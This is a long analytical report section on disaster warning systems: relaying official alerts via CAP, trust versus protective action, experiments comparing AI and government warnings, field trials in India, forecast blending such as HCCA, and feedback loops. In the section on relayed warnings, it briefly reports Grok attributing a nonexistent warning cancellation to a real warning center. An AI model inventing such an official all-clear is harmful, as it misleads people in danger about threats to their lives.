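One argument for sending warnings through many channels is that official ones fail. Gerard (2026), in *NWS suffers another nationwide comms outage during active thunderstorms*, reports that the Weather Service lost its communications for more than 90 minutes on 5 September 2026, and that its Lake Charles office could not send warnings. A similar failure in August had disrupted warnings during an outbreak of severe weather. Official messages may also arrive hours late, as in Valencia, or in a language the recipients don't understand. Many people check a search engine or a map on their phone long before they visit a government website.

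The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because technology companies do two different things. When Google shows a government warning in its search results, it helps the warning reach more people without adding another opinion. In *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that*, Beaty (2025) wants platforms to go further and put official alerts at the top of relevant searches during an emergency. Few people who want warnings to come from a single voice would object.

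Keeping to a single voice is harder when a company publishes its own forecasts. If a company's map shows severe flooding on a river but the national service has issued no warning, residents cannot tell whether the service disagrees, has not noticed or is about to act. But banning such forecasts would do the most harm on rivers for which the national service has no forecast. The sensible compromise is probably to show any official warning first, label the company's forecast as a forecast, and leave instructions such as "evacuate" to the authorities. Google's Flood Hub already does part of this in its notice.

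To handle an outage like the one in September, the service needs a second way to send warnings out of its buildings. More channels would not have solved that outage, because websites and apps cannot relay a warning that never leaves the forecast office.

### How a relayed warning keeps its source

The Common Alerting Protocol (CAP) lets many channels carry the same official warning. It stores the warning in labelled fields rather than as a block of text, and the fields closely match what a good warning contains.

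| Part of the warning | CAP fields |
|---|---|
| Source | Sender's identifier and name |
| Hazard | Event, severity, certainty, description |
| Place | Area name, and a shape that software can draw on a map |
| Time | Expected start and expiry |
| What to do | Instruction |

The forecaster's software fills in these fields once. In the United States, the message then goes to FEMA's Integrated Public Alert and Warning System, which distributes it to phone networks, broadcasters and other services. A phone might show two lines and a website a full page, but both can display the same sender and expiry time because the message includes them.

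Each record also has its own identifier and a label marking it as a new alert, an update or a cancellation. An update or cancellation refers to the earlier record, so an app can replace the old message. A chatbot would need to look up this information before announcing that a tsunami warning had ended.

One record can also hold the same warning in several languages. That could prevent errors like one in 2024, when Facebook automatically translated a correct Spanish post about Hurricane Beryl into English and turned "storm surge" into "cyclonic dizziness". A platform with the official English text would not need to translate the Spanish. But Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues say neither the Weather Service nor WMO has solved the technical problem of sending the English and translated products together. Many Weather Service systems still use a character set that cannot represent Chinese.

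The National Weather Service currently writes its warnings in an older format and converts them to the Common Alerting Protocol (CAP). This limits the use of precise map data. In *Public Information Statement 26-62* (2026), the agency proposed making CAP the primary format and asked for comments by 21 September 2026.

A valid CAP record can still be a poor warning, because CAP requires a sender but not a start time, an expiry or an instruction on what to do. An issuer can add a digital signature so that a relay can check that the record is genuine and unaltered, but the signature does not cover a screenshot or a chatbot's paraphrase. Grok, for example, attributed a nonexistent cancellation to the correct warning center. A relay should therefore show the official fields unchanged, link to the original, and keep any AI explanation visibly separate.

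## Trust in AI warnings and whether people act on them

Even a complete warning from a clearly named source protects people only if they act on it. Researchers often survey people about whether they trust a warning because trust is easy to ask about. People's actions are harder to observe and depend on many things besides trust.

### How trust and action come apart

In July 2020 a crew working on a siren in Carnation, a town of about 2,000 people in Washington State, accidentally set it off, and a loudspeaker falsely announced that the dam upstream had failed. Nautilus, a science magazine, reports that one resident, Collienne Becker, believed the message, loaded her dogs into the car and drove towards higher ground. After a mile she found a horse trailer stuck across the road. Traffic out of town in the other direction was at a standstill, so she went home and waited for the water.

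Becker believed the siren, but she would have been standing in her driveway if the dam had broken. If a survey had asked only whether she believed the siren, her answer would have been counted as a success.

Four terms help to describe cases like this:

- *Credibility* is how believable a message or its source seems.
- *Trust* is the willingness to depend on a source when it would hurt to be wrong.
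- *Appropriate reliance* means depending on a source when it is likely to be right and not when it is likely to be wrong.
- *Protective action* is what a person does to avoid harm, such as leaving home or moving livestock.

A resident may find a company's flood map credible and still wait to hear from the mayor before leaving, because she doesn't trust the company with that decision. Forecasters showed appropriate reliance during Hurricane Melissa when they gave weight to ECMWF's AI model for the storm's track but not for its strength.

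People may also understand the danger but have too few options. In *Including vulnerable communities in extreme weather early warning systems*, Jagnani and Pande describe Jogender Yadav, who received no warning before his village in the Indian state of Bihar flooded in 2022. He took his cattle to higher ground on a government barge while his wife stayed on the roof to guard their property. A warning would have given them more time, but someone would still have had to guard the house.

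Suppose a flood threatens 1,000 households. If 80% get the warning, 75% of those believe it and 60% of those can leave in time, then 360 households get out. Raising belief to 90% would increase that to 432. Raising the share able to leave to 80% instead, perhaps with buses and a safe place for animals, would increase it to 480.

### Experiments on AI and human sources

*Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI* reports two online experiments with a total of 599 residents of China. Participants trusted government warnings more than AI warnings. When both sources gave the same message, trust rose further, and so did people's intention to protect themselves.

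When the two sources disagreed, participants tended to follow whichever gave the higher warning, partly because they expected to regret ignoring it. So people may act on a source they trust less if it warns of greater danger. This could make a false alarm from an AI system more disruptive than its low trust rating suggests. It could also limit the harm from a chatbot's false all-clear, if people can still see the official warning.

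People may also forgive a machine's mistakes less readily than a person's. An abstract presented at a media research conference in July 2025 describes an experiment to test this with 420 participants from a disaster-prone community. Each would see a simulated social media feed with a hurricane alert attributed to either an AI or a person. The alert would give either the correct shelter or a wrong address that local people would easily recognise. The researchers expected AI messages to seem less credible and AI mistakes to damage trust more. But the abstract is written in the future tense and contains no results, so it is not evidence that people judge AI errors more harshly.

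Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin found what looks like the opposite of the Chinese result. *AI to the rescue?*, an article in the university magazine Texas Connect, describes how they ran AI-written and human-written advertisements about emergency preparedness on Facebook in February 2025 and compared clicks, comments and likes. The AI-written messages caused more concern and people often judged them more credible, while the human-written ones made people feel safer. Lucy Atkinson, one of the researchers, points out that people who feel safe may see no need to prepare.

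The article does not report the number of people or the size of the differences. Facebook's software also helps decide who sees each advertisement, so the two groups of readers may have differed from the start. Clicking on an advertisement about winter weather is also very different from leaving home in a flood.

The two results may not conflict, because the researchers varied different things. In China they varied who issued the warning, while in Texas they varied who wrote it, and the article does not say whether readers knew this. People may find an AI's writing clear and convincing but trust it less once they learn that an AI wrote it. An agency that issues an AI-drafted warning under its own name is closer to the Texas case, at least until it discloses the AI's role.

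Cheng's *Building trust in AI during crises* reports surveys of the public and of professional crisis communicators in the United States and the United Kingdom. The public wanted to know when AI had helped create a message. Clear disclosure increased their trust, especially when the message emphasised human oversight. In the UK, higher trust in AI led to more trust in the organisation, while in the US it made people more likely to share messages. Professionals who used AI more often were also more anxious about its risks and about being replaced by it.

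Cheng's account omits sample sizes and effect sizes, so it is hard to know how much disclosure helps. Emphasizing human oversight could also lead people to rely on warnings more than they should. If the human review is only a formal sign-off, a label that mentions it may raise trust without making the warnings more accurate.

All these studies recorded what people said, felt or clicked when no hazard was approaching. Simulated alerts measure intentions, and participants in an online experiment can choose to evacuate without facing traffic or having to move cattle. Such experiments are useful for comparing two versions of a message but poor at predicting how many people will leave. Surveys after real alerts have a different limitation. The Android survey after the Marmara earthquake, for example, reached only people whose phones had received an alert.

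### What makes professionals rely on AI

Forecasters and emergency managers see many more forecasts than the public does, so they have a better chance of learning when to depend on a model.

The best-documented reason for relying on an AI forecasting model is its track record. For example, the specialist forecasting Hurricane Melissa's path favoured the AI models that had done best that season. This evidence comes from forecasters' decisions and written explanations, not from measurements of their trust. Forecasters can also be slow to rely on a model that performs well, as they were with Google's track forecasts in 2025.

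*Local testing* gives users reason to think that a model that has performed well elsewhere will also perform well in their area. Before India's agriculture ministry sent AI forecasts to farmers in 2025, researchers tested how well models predicted the arrival of the monsoon rains, which matters more to a farmer choosing a sowing date than a model's average error worldwide. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) explains that the test results and the practicalities of running the models in real time led to the choice of ECMWF's AIFS and Google's NeuralGCM.

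The 2025 monsoon was a hard first season to forecast because it reached southern India very early and then stalled. In forecasts started on 20 May, both models predicted the heavy rain in the south in late May and then a dry period of almost three weeks across much of central India. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one event in one year.

Snair and colleagues report on PreventionWeb that emergency managers often start out sceptical of AI and become more willing to use it once they have tried it. Managers who have seen only a tool's successes may also become less careful, so training should include some of its failures. For example, a manager who has seen a drafting tool invent a road closure knows what to check.

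Researchers often propose explanation as another basis for trust. In an opinion article, *Cultivating trust in AI for disaster management*, Kuglitsch, Pelivan and colleagues (2024) distinguish explanations of a single output from explanations of how a model generally behaves. The first kind might show why a system detected a particular earthquake, and the second why it repeatedly fails. They also want developers to tell users how uncertain an output is and what threshold triggers a warning. They do not test whether these measures improve decisions, and a convincing explanation of a wrong forecast could make decisions worse.

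Professionals want to know who will be responsible if the AI is wrong. Municipal staff raised this question in a pilot of Climate RADAR, a system in which a language model turns data on floods and heat into recommendations for residents, volunteers and officials (Geunsik Lim, 2026, *A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience*). The system logged every recommendation with the time, model version and data sources. Lim reports that this increased trust among staff, who gave it an average rating of 4.4 out of 5.

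The logs are worth keeping because they would help an investigator find out why the system gave bad advice. But the pilot is weak evidence that logging itself creates trust, because Lim does not report a comparison with staff who used the same system without logs. The wider evaluation, with 52 participants, produced an almost identical trust score of 4.41, compared with 3.38 for the existing methods, so staff may have liked the system as a whole rather than the logs in particular.

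Lim also reports that the share of people who took the recommended action rose from 41.9% to 79.4%, and the typical response time fell from 20.3 to 11.7 minutes. These figures combine the pilot with the controlled study. In one simulation, the conventional alert read only "Flood risk in your area", whereas Climate RADAR gave personal instructions. A well-written message without AI might have achieved much of the improvement.

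Simpler words, pictograms and step-by-step directions to a shelter also seem to have helped people act on warnings, especially older participants. With these changes, the share who took the recommended action within 15 minutes rose from 63% to 75% among older participants and from 78% to 80% overall.

None of this shows that people relied on the system appropriately. One of Lim's calibration charts compares the predicted risk with how often people acted, rather than with how often the hazard occurred. A system could look well calibrated on that chart because people acted on its false alarms.

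### False alarms and the cry-wolf effect

Carnation's siren gave eight false alarms in four years. It did not use AI, but the case shows how repeated errors can weaken trust in a warning system. "I just don't trust it anymore," Becker told Nautilus. She said that if the siren went off now, she would probably panic and then wait to find out whether it was real. Each time it sounded, the mayor drove to the evacuation site and found that nobody else was coming. Yet the director of the town's senior centre says the alarms left her organisation better prepared to evacuate.

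Research on the cry-wolf effect, in which false alarms make people less likely to respond, is just as divided. In laboratory experiments he described in 1984, Shlomo Breznitz threatened people with painful shocks and then cancelled the shocks. Each false alarm made the warnings less credible. Simmons and Sutter (2009) linked high regional rates of false tornado warnings to more deaths and injuries. But a review published in 2015 concluded that much of the research on hurricanes, tornadoes and floods had found no cry-wolf effect.

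About three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms, so tornadoes should be a good test of whether false alarms discourage people from acting on warnings. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed more than 4,000 residents of the south-eastern United States. People were very bad at estimating how often warnings were false, and those in areas with many false alarms still sought shelter at some of the highest rates.

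The studies probably disagree partly because they measured different things. In Breznitz's laboratory, people knew at once that an alarm was false, but someone who shelters from a tornado that touches down 20 km away may think the warning was right. The survey also relied on people's accounts of their own behaviour, while the study of casualties compared regions that may differ in other ways, such as how many people live in mobile homes.

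If this explanation is right, the effect should be strongest when everyone can see that a fault caused a false alarm, as in Carnation. Even then, people react differently. In January 2018 Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly sent a phone alert about an incoming missile and took 38 minutes to correct it. In a study by DeYoung, Sutton and colleagues (2019), at least one person said he could never trust the agency again, while others said they would be better prepared next time. Many had checked with neighbours or noticed that no sirens were sounding. Researchers call this search for confirmation *milling*, and because of it people rarely act on one alert alone.

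Missed events also affect trust. Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023) had people spend points on protection over ten simulated seasons. People who received frequent false alarms spent less than those with accurate forecasts, while people whose forecasts often missed events spent more, with or without a warning, because they had stopped believing forecasts of no event. A service that raises its warning threshold to protect its credibility may therefore lose credibility by missing more events.

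To choose a threshold, a service needs to know how large the cry-wolf effect is, if it exists. Suppose a service warns of 60% of floods and 70% of residents respond, so that 42% of residents act before a typical flood. A lower threshold would catch 80% of floods but cause more false alarms. If the response rate fell to 60%, 48% of residents would act and the change would be worth making on this measure, but at 50% only 40% would act. The break-even response rate is 52.5%. Nobody seems to have measured how far the response to AI-based warnings falls after false alarms.

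### Field evidence from India

Field studies come closer to measuring protective action, because the hazard is real and people give something up by acting. Three large programmes in India are often cited together, although they tested different things.

| Programme | Source of the forecast | What researchers assigned at random |
|---|---|---|
| Flood alerts in Bihar | Google's AI model | Local volunteers to pass on the alerts |
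| Monsoon forecast in Telangana | Potsdam Institute, without a stated use of AI | The forecast itself |
| Monsoon text messages in 13 states, 2025 | AI models | Nothing, according to the published accounts |

### Volunteers and flood alerts in Bihar

Fortune (2020) reported that in preliminary work by Yale University and Google in India, an alert doubled the chance that people would protect themselves, and about 65% of recipients acted. Such a comparison can mislead if people who get alerts differ from those who don't, for instance because smartphone owners are often richer and better educated. J-PAL's *Disseminating Flood Warnings to Increase Disaster Preparedness in India* cites a 2019 survey in which only about one person in five in rural Bihar used a smartphone.

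The later trial was designed around this problem. According to its public registration, *Experimental Evaluation of a Flood Forecasting Tool* (Jagnani and Pande, 2019), a computer randomly divided 319 *panchayats*, local councils that each cover two to five villages, into two groups. In 160 of them, volunteers passed on Google's flood alerts by loudspeaker, door-to-door visits, phone calls and text messages. The other 159 had no volunteers, but Android phones received the alerts in both groups.

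The trial can therefore show what volunteers add to an AI-based alert, but not whether Google's forecast works better than a conventional forecast or no forecast.

*The impact of a flood forecasting tool on socioeconomic outcomes in Bihar* (2025), by the research organisation IDinsight, gives early results from a survey of 5,582 households after the 2023 floods. The table compares households in areas with volunteers to those in areas without.

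| Difference in areas with volunteers | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Additional alerts per household | 2.40 | 3.52 |
| More likely to receive any alert | 26% | 71% |
| More likely to receive one before the water arrived | 45% | 83% |
| More likely to say they trust the alerts completely | 56% | 91% |

The percentage increases that IDinsight reports imply that households without volunteers received fewer than one alert per season on average, so many of them would have received none.

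Trust was higher in areas with volunteers, but the trial does not show why. People may trust a neighbour more than a phone, or they may have received more alerts and seen floods follow, since Jagnani and Pande say that satellite images confirmed the alerts' accuracy. The larger difference in 2023 does not prove that trust grew, because each percentage depends on how many people trusted the alerts in areas without volunteers that year.

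J-PAL's *Flood Early Warning Systems for Rural Populations in South Asia* reports the most direct result on behaviour. Inland households in areas with volunteers were 42.8% more likely to take protective action before a flood than inland households elsewhere. That could mean a rise from 35% to 50% or from 7% to 10%, which would differ greatly in practical value. The result is also weaker evidence than one for all households, because it covers only those inland.

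IDinsight also reports that households in areas with volunteers spent about 6,890 rupees (35.51%) less on treating illness and 1,730 rupees (8.92%) less on injuries. Both percentages imply the same starting figure of about 19,400 rupees, so they are probably shares of total medical spending rather than the fall in each kind of spending. Among the households worst hit by floods, those in areas with volunteers scored 0.16 standard deviations higher on economic well-being and were less likely to borrow money or cut back on essentials.

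Households reported these outcomes to surveyors. Villagers know whether their village has a volunteer with a loudspeaker, so people in villages with one may remember more alerts or give answers they think the researchers want. IDinsight also reports that the households receiving the most alerts prepared better and were healthier, but researchers did not randomly assign the number of alerts each household received. Jagnani and Pande still listed the trial as ongoing in September 2025.

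Even with these limits, Bihar provides the best evidence here that people act on AI-based warnings when somebody they can talk to delivers them.

### Monsoon forecasts for farmers

A farmer who sows too early can lose seed and money in a dry spell, so a monsoon forecast matters even though it is not an evacuation warning. In *The value of forecasts*, Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2024) randomly divided 250 villages in the southern Indian state of Telangana into three groups. One hundred villages received a forecast, 50 received insurance and 100 received neither (J-PAL, *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India*). The forecast, made about 40 days ahead, gave 11 to 19 June as the probable start of the monsoon.

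Farmers who received the monsoon forecast held expectations 27% closer to the predicted date than farmers in the comparison villages. Among recipients, those who had expected an earlier monsoon than forecast reduced the land they cultivated by 22%, while those who had expected a later one increased it by 21%. Those who had already expected the predicted date did not change their land use.

An average over all the farmers could have made it look as if nobody had responded, because the increases and decreases would largely have cancelled out. Studies of warnings could have the same problem. If an accurate flood map persuades people in danger to leave and people on high ground to stay, the number of evacuees may hardly change even though many more people are safe.

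Overall, the farmers with forecasts were slightly better off, with food consumption per person 7% higher than in the comparison villages. Severe flooding made the effects on profits hard to measure. The forecast was extremely accurate that year, so the trial shows how farmers respond to an accurate forecast. In tests on the past 50 years, the forecast was correct about 73% of the time, so farmers would adjust to a wrong forecast in roughly one year out of four.

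The 2025 AI programme was far larger, with India's government texting monsoon forecasts to 38.8 million farmers in 13 states, according to IANS's *Govt deploys AI tools to improve crop productivity, farmer livelihoods*. PxD, which led the design of the messages, reports in *Scaling farmers’ access to accurate, timely, and relevant weather forecasts* that farmers received weekly updates until continuous rain reached their area. University of Chicago researchers had earlier found that farmers often hear that the monsoon has reached India's southern tip and then wait for it to reach them. In 2025 the monsoon stalled on the way for about 20 days, so an update during the pause could have been especially useful.

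In phone surveys about the government's forecasts in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar, 31–52% of farmers said they had adjusted their planting decisions. Applied to all recipients, that would be about 12 to 20 million people, but the surveys covered only two of the 13 states. Some farmers would also have changed their plans anyway, and there was no comparison group to estimate how many. Government call centres conducted the surveys, which may have encouraged favourable answers.

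PxD also reports that 90% of farmers in a 2024 pilot found the forecasts useful for planting decisions. The pilot took place before the AI programme began and used forecasts from India's weather service and the Potsdam Institute.

The AI messages probably changed what some farmers planted and when, because a similar forecast did so in the Telangana trial. The size of the effect is unknown, but the government could measure it by sending messages to a randomly chosen set of districts a few weeks before the rest, or by testing two versions of the wording. India's weather service launched its own AI monsoon forecast in May 2026 (Mukherjee, 2026, *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*), which gives the government another opportunity to do this.

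A trial planned for 2026 in northern Bangladesh would help to distinguish people who don't believe a flood warning from those who can't act on it. The Xylom reports that the charity GiveDirectly intended to include more than 100,000 families, comparing those who receive cash before a flood, cash afterwards, only a warning, or nothing. If families given cash early protect themselves much more than those given only a warning, lack of money was probably a bigger obstacle than lack of trust.

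## How events and users correct a warning system

A field trial can show why people fail to act on a warning, but the next warning improves only if somebody uses the result to change the system. That process is a *feedback loop*, and it needs four parts:

- a record of what the system predicted and what people decided
- an observation of what happened
- a comparison of the two
- someone with the power to change the system

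After each storm, analysts at the US National Hurricane Center settle on a *best track*, their considered estimate of the storm's path and strength, and the center compares every forecast with it. The center's verification page offers a public database of individual Atlantic forecast errors going back to 1970. Before each season, staff review which models go into the blends that forecasters use.

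Feedback loops differ greatly in speed, and the speed affects what they can correct.

| Loop | Time it takes | Example | Errors it can correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic correction | Hours | A blend that adjusts each model for its past errors | Errors that repeat and that instruments measure |
| Updates to models and procedures | Months | Adding a model to a blend | Weak models and outdated settings |
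| Public inquiries | Years | The judicial inquiry in Valencia | Failures of staffing, authority and law |

Automatic corrections are based on hundreds of ordinary forecasts, but they only cover quantities that are measured. An inquiry usually studies a single disaster, though it can find problems those measurements miss, such as the person in charge being asleep.

### Automatic correction and HCCA

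The simplest automatic correction shifts an earlier model run to match the storm's latest position. This removes the error in the starting position but not the model's systematic errors, such as a tendency to make storms too weak.

The HFIP Corrected Consensus Approach (HCCA), a blend of models that is often competitive with the official hurricane forecast, is designed to correct those recurring errors. HFIP is the US programme that developed it. The National Hurricane Center's *NHC Track and Intensity Models* (2026) lists 11 models as inputs. HCCA weights each model by how well it did in a set of past forecasts, called the training set.

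Simon and Penny (2017), in *An evaluation of the HFIP Corrected Consensus Approach (HCCA)*, compare it to an older blend from Florida State University. Krishnamurti, Vijaya Kumar and colleagues, in *Superensemble Forecasts for Weather and Climate*, give the general form of that older method:

Corrected forecast = Ō + a₁(F₁ − F̄₁) + a₂(F₂ − F̄₂) + …

Ō is the average observed value in the training set. For the first model, F₁ is the new forecast, F̄₁ is the average forecast in the training set, and a₁ is the weight. The weights are those that minimize the squared errors in the training set. HCCA's details differ, but an example with two models shows the principle.

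Suppose the storms in the training set had average winds of 80 knots. Model A forecast 70 knots on average, which was 10 too low, and Model B forecast 85, which was 5 too high. After we remove these biases, A's remaining errors are typically 10 knots and B's are 15. If those errors are unrelated and the weights must add up to 1, the best weights are 0.69 for A and 0.31 for B.

Now A forecasts 90 knots for a new storm and B forecasts 95. The corrected forecast is

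80 + 0.69 × (90 − 70) + 0.31 × (95 − 85) ≈ 97 knots

A simple average of the two models' forecasts would give 92.5 knots. The corrected forecast is higher than both, which an average can never be. This helps when most models underestimate a storm that is about to strengthen rapidly.

The blend's typical error in this example is 8.3 knots, compared with 10 for the better model. The improvement depends on the models making different mistakes. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8, the blend's typical error would be 9.8 knots, and B would hardly be worth including. B's weight would also fall to −0.24. Krishnamurti and Simon (2012), in *FSU Multimodel Ensembles for HFIP*, confirm that such blends can have negative weights. A negative weight makes sense here because when B is higher than A, both are probably too high.

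HCCA corrects each new forecast within hours, but new errors may take much longer to influence those corrections, because they affect the weights only once they are in the training set. In *HCCA*, a former developer of the system describes updating that set and testing new input models as part of the job.

Learning how much weight to give each model also takes many cases. Krishnamurti and Simon wanted about 60 past forecasts to get stable weights, and acknowledged that forecasters can't always have that many. Their own blend had up to 231 weights, one for each combination of 11 models, seven lead times and three quantities. A new AI model has few past forecasts from which to calculate weights. This is probably why the Hurricane Center's list for June 2026 includes Google's model in the simple averages for track, intensity and storm size, but not in HCCA.

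The weighting improves some forecasts but not others. In the Atlantic in 2025, HCCA's average track error three days ahead was 162 km, compared with 183 km for the main simple average. For wind strength at the same lead time, the weighted and simple averages were about equally accurate. Cangialosi and colleagues found that over 2023–2025 the simple average was slightly better for Atlantic tracks at longer lead times. Simon and Penny report that how well HCCA performs relative to a simple average can change from one forecast to the next. Past errors are a good guide to the weights only while the models and the storms stay similar.

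### Updates between seasons

Adding a new kind of model takes longer than reweighting old ones. DeMaria (2024) tested AI models on storms from 2023, using the Hurricane Center's verification procedure, and found that adding them to a blend reduced the blend's track error by up to 11%. The center added Google's model to its simple averages only after a full season of use. In *Thinking about El Niño, Hurricane Season 2026, and AI*, the hurricane specialist Bryan Norcross says that for most of the 2025 season nobody knew how much weight to give Google's forecasts.

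This caution is reasonable, but developers can replace a model faster than forecasters can build a record of its errors. According to Lowry, Google was already showing forecasts from an experimental successor, WeatherNext 3, by September 2026, so the record from 2025 is for an older model. Developers can shorten the wait for a new record by testing each new version on past storms before its live trial.

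Feedback between seasons also changes what the public sees. The Hurricane Center draws its forecast cone, which shows the probable path of a storm's centre, from circles along the forecast track. Each circle is large enough to contain two-thirds of the official forecast errors from the previous five years. Because recent forecasts were more accurate, the radius of the five-day circle for the Atlantic shrank by 24 km in 2026, to 370 km. If future errors resemble past ones, the storm's centre will still fall outside a given circle about a third of the time.

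A fair comparison between seasons has to allow for how hard the storms were to predict. In 2025, the official three-day Atlantic wind forecasts had an average error of 15.8 knots, 45% more than in the previous five years. The error of the simple formula used as a baseline rose by 65%, because the storms were harder to predict. Relative to that baseline, the forecasters' skill improved from 43% to 50%, though a manager who saw only their average error might conclude that they had got worse.

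### Reviews after a disaster

A *service assessment* is a review of how a warning service performed in one event. It can find faults that a table of forecast errors doesn't show. For example, the inspector general's review found that the river flood warning for Kerrville was never sent to phones, although verification would have counted that warning as a success.

Reviewers may identify a fault without having the power to make anyone fix it. The National Weather Service can change which warnings go to phones, but only state legislators can require a Texas county to appoint a trained emergency coordinator. Kerr County now has sirens, but the law on coordinators has not changed.

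Inquiries into responsibility are slower still. The judge investigating the Valencia floods had not finished two years later. Witnesses who fear prosecution have good reason to say as little as possible, so a criminal inquiry is a poor way to learn quickly. A warning service can publish its technical findings first, as the US Geological Survey did within six weeks of its false earthquake alert. Incident reporting rules can set a deadline for publishing them.

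Reviews of disasters are also subject to the forecaster's dilemma. A change that would have helped in one deadly flood might cause needless alarms on fifty other occasions. A warning service could therefore also review a few ordinary warnings, chosen at random each season, in the same detail.

### Corrections to GANNET

GANNET SituationHub is an AI system that summarises humanitarian crises for aid workers. A language model writes the summaries from a library of documents, a method known as *retrieval-augmented generation*. The system helps aid agencies decide where to send help after a disaster rather than warning of one, but the published account of its mistakes is unusually frank. *Beyond the algorithm*, by Mahanta and Johnson, describes three mistakes that are relevant to warning systems.

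After the Myanmar earthquake of March 2025, GANNET took in media reports that turned out to be government propaganda. The software didn't detect them because they looked like ordinary crisis updates. The Myanmar Information Management Unit found them during a manual review, and staff at Data Friendly Space, the organisation behind GANNET, excluded them from the analysis.

The system also cited a UNICEF appeal but took the information from a similar document about Cameroon, because the source was mislabelled. A reader who checked only that the citation looked credible would have missed the error.

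GANNET merged information from Gaza and the West Bank into one summary. Mahanta and Johnson say this hid how severe conditions in Gaza were and misrepresented the different needs of the West Bank. Such a summary could mislead someone deciding where to send supplies even if every sentence in it were accurate.

Analysts edited faulty text by hand before publication, which protected the readers of that one report. When they saw a pattern of errors, they documented it and passed it to the technical team, which changed the system's instructions or its choice of sources. Otherwise, analysts would have had to fix the same mistake in every report. For Gaza and the West Bank, the team reconfigured the system to work by governorate, the local administrative area.

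Mahanta and Johnson conclude that organisations should learn from human overrides. That seems right, and the Myanmar case also shows the value of outside users with local knowledge. But the account is the organisation's own and gives no error rates from before and after the changes, so we can't tell how often similar mistakes still get through. Data Friendly Space could measure this by having local experts check a random sample of published summaries, including those nobody complained about.

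### When a warning prevents the harm

Feedback is hardest to interpret when a warning works. Suppose a service predicts that a flood will kill 20 people, everyone leaves, and nobody dies. The prediction was wrong only because people acted on it. An observer who looks only at the death toll will count this *self-defeating warning* as a false alarm.

Training an AI model on such records could make its forecasts dangerously optimistic. Suppose a certain kind of flood kills 20 people without a warning and 4 with one, and officials warned people in 80% of past floods of this kind. The average death toll in the records will be 7.2. A model trained on them will predict about 7 deaths for the next flood, so an official may think a warning could save at most 7 people, when it would save 16.

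A warning service should verify its hazard and impact forecasts separately. To verify the hazard forecast, it can check whether the river reached the predicted level, which doesn't depend on who left home. To verify the impact forecast, it needs to record who received a warning and what they did, as well as the deaths and damage. The impact model should predict the harm if nobody acted, with a separate estimate of how much a warning would reduce it.

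Damage to buildings is often a better check on an impact forecast than deaths are, because deaths also depend on how many people evacuated. If the service predicted that 300 homes would flood and 290 did, the forecast was good even if nobody was hurt. To find out how many lives the warning saved, researchers need a comparison group, as in the trial of flood volunteers in Bihar. They can't ethically withhold a life-saving warning to create one, but they can compare different ways of delivering it.

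Sometimes the response to a warning changes the hazard. If a dam operator empties part of a reservoir because of a flood forecast, the river downstream may never reach the predicted level. The warning service should then verify its forecasts of rainfall and flow into the reservoir, and record what the operator did.

### Places without instruments or damage records

A feedback loop can't correct errors that nobody observes. NewsNext's *Data gaps hinder AI's disaster forecasting potential* (2026) reports only 11% worldwide compliance with the Global Basic Observing Network, an international standard for sharing weather observations. By the third quarter of 2026, 65 members of the World Meteorological Organization met the requirements for surface observations. For observations higher in the atmosphere, the number had stalled at about 32, with large gaps over parts of Africa, Asia and the oceans.

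Rich countries also lack some of the data needed to check forecasts. Cangialosi and colleagues say that much of the Atlantic has too little data to verify fully how far a hurricane's strong winds extend. Poorer countries, though, may be unable to check even the basic forecast.

These gaps also bias the corrections. Suppose a flood model covers 1,000 rivers, of which 200 have gauges, mostly in rich countries. An update that improves forecasts for those 200 rivers will look like an improvement overall, even if it worsens forecasts for the other 800. Developers should report results by region and state how many places they could not check.

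More instruments are the best remedy. A UN-backed fund, the Systematic Observations Financing Facility, is supporting 32% of its target countries, according to NewsNext. Until stations exist, satellite images can show how far a flood spread, although a satellite may pass over after the water has gone. Residents can also mark the highest water level on a wall or post, which costs almost nothing.

Damage records need no advanced technology. A local official could write down the date, the place, the depth of the water, the number of homes damaged and whether a warning had arrived. The last item matters most for feedback, because without it nobody can tell whether the forecast was wrong or was correct but never reached people.

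### People who received nothing

User feedback has a similar gap, because the people a warning system failed completely are often the least likely to tell its operators. The Android survey after the Marmara earthquake did not reach these people.

Suppose an alert reaches 600 of the 1,000 people in danger, and 90% of them call it useful. The operator can truthfully report 90% satisfaction among recipients, although the alert helped only 540 people, or 54% of those who needed it. If the operator then improves the wording, satisfaction may rise to 95% while 400 people still don't receive the alert.

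To find people an alert missed, the operator has to start from a list of people or homes in the danger area, rather than a list of recipients. Surveyors can visit a random sample of those homes and ask whether any warning arrived, when and how. A phone survey is cheaper but leaves out people without phones, who are more likely than most to have missed the alert. Complaints on social media are also useful clues, but they can't show how many people an alert missed.

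Ratings of machine translations have the same problem. Readers can give a poor translation a thumbs down, but people whose language is not on the website have nothing to rate.

### When AI is part of the forecast it should check

When a forecaster and a model disagree, the public has a reason to look more closely at both. This check works only while the two are at least partly independent, but hurricane specialists now use Google's forecasts to make their own.

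Suppose a specialist correctly estimates where a storm will make landfall, but an AI model puts the landfall 100 km too far east. If the specialist gives both estimates equal weight, the official forecast will be 50 km too far east. It will also differ from the model by only 50 km instead of 100, which may make the model's error harder to notice.

Blending is still worthwhile when it reduces the average error, as it usually does. But people shouldn't treat agreement between the official forecast and the AI model as confirmation by separate sources.

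This problem is older than today's AI. *Hurricane forecasts using a suite of large-scale models*, by Krishnamurti, Biswas and colleagues, describes how the Florida State blend of 2004–2006 used the official forecast as one of its inputs. A forecaster who consulted the blend would have been looking partly at the center's own previous forecast.

The observations may not be independent either. The Hurricane Center's analysts use judgement to draw the best track and deliberately smooth out short-term changes. Google's model was trained on records of this kind, so it could reproduce their errors and still score well against them. The same can happen with a reanalysis.

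One affordable remedy is for specialists to write down their own estimates for a sample of forecasts before they look at the AI output. The center could later compare both with what happened. Another is to keep running a version of each blend without AI, which would show what the AI adds and provide a check when the models disagree. Testing forecasts against raw readings from aircraft and weather stations would also reduce reliance on the best track.

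### Fewer observations

Cutting observations damages several parts of a feedback loop. Forecasts start from a less accurate picture of the atmosphere, future models learn from worse data, and there are fewer measurements to check forecasts against. Krishnamurti and Vijaya Kumar's team found that poorer rainfall estimates in the training period made their blend's later rainfall forecasts worse, so bad measurements can reduce forecast accuracy well after the day they are taken.

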